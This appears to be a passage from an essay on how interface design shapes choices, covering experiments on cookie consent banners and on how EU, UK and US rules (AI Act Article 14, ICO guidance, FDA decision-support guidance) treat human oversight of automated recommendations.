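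Equal buttons did not bring people's choices into line with their stated preferences. With equal buttons, 17% of participants refused or customised cookies, but in a survey after the task, 31% said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way. Half said they had accepted cookies out of habit. Highlighting the decline button raised the share who refused or customised to 34%. Highlighting the accept button made no clear difference, perhaps because most people were already clicking it automatically.

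*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in which 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen consent banners, first on assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu cut the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from 24%, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, from 14%.

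Hiding "accept all" had an even larger effect. Acceptances fell by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 points in ordinary browsing, from starting rates of 65% and 61%. In ordinary browsing, many people closed the banner without answering instead of looking for the hidden button. More than half of participants (52.2%) believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance.

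Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a banner that showed all the options, and needing an extra click to reach the settings increased that time by more than half. Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people choose once for the whole browser would benefit them far more than any improvement to the banners. A company might likewise gain more from asking fewer questions than from making both answers equally quick. However, in Yan's experiment with AI agents, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions.

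### What oversight law requires

People who choose cookie settings are deciding about their own data, and a regulator doesn't have to work out which choice is correct. Decision support is different because one answer is usually better than the other, and the consequences often fall on somebody else.

California's rule could still be a model if lawmakers can identify which answer protects the person affected. Such a rule would forbid IPIC from requiring an explanation only when an official rejects a proposed immigration action. It would allow Kentucky to require a reason before a judge orders anything other than release without payment. It would offer little guidance for a child-welfare call, where either answer may hurt someone.

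The main laws on human oversight focus on whether a person can reject a recommendation at all. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit and border control. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it.

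The article doesn't address how the effort of overriding compares with that of accepting. A screen with a text box only on Reject still lets people override, so a developer could argue that it complies. A critic could reply that oversight isn't effective if the screen discourages disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

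Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes it harder to accept a system's output for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

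In the UK, the effort of rejecting a recommendation could affect which rules apply. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), these rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The regulator's guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a draft from March, and a statutory code of practice is to follow.

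The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person to have real influence over a decision before it applies, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In 2019 the ICO had already advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Requiring staff to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation doesn't remove their authority, but if it leads them to accept nearly everything unread, the organisation may be making automated decisions without the required safeguards. Tests of whether staff catch planted errors would be better evidence on that point than a policy stating that they are free to disagree.

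US rules on medical software also depend on whether a professional can realistically review the advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. Such a program must, among other things, let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the program works, what data it uses and what information is missing for the particular patient. These recommendations cover the information a doctor gets but don't address how many steps it takes to disagree with the software.

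Urgent decisions are the exception, because the FDA considers a doctor unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation when time is critical. It also notes that people rely too much on software more often when they must act urgently. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

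The FDA includes drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt from device regulation. When they are exempt, the hospital and its software supplier largely decide whether an override takes one click or a written reason. It is less clear whether a hard stop is exempt, because the exemption does not cover software intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement.
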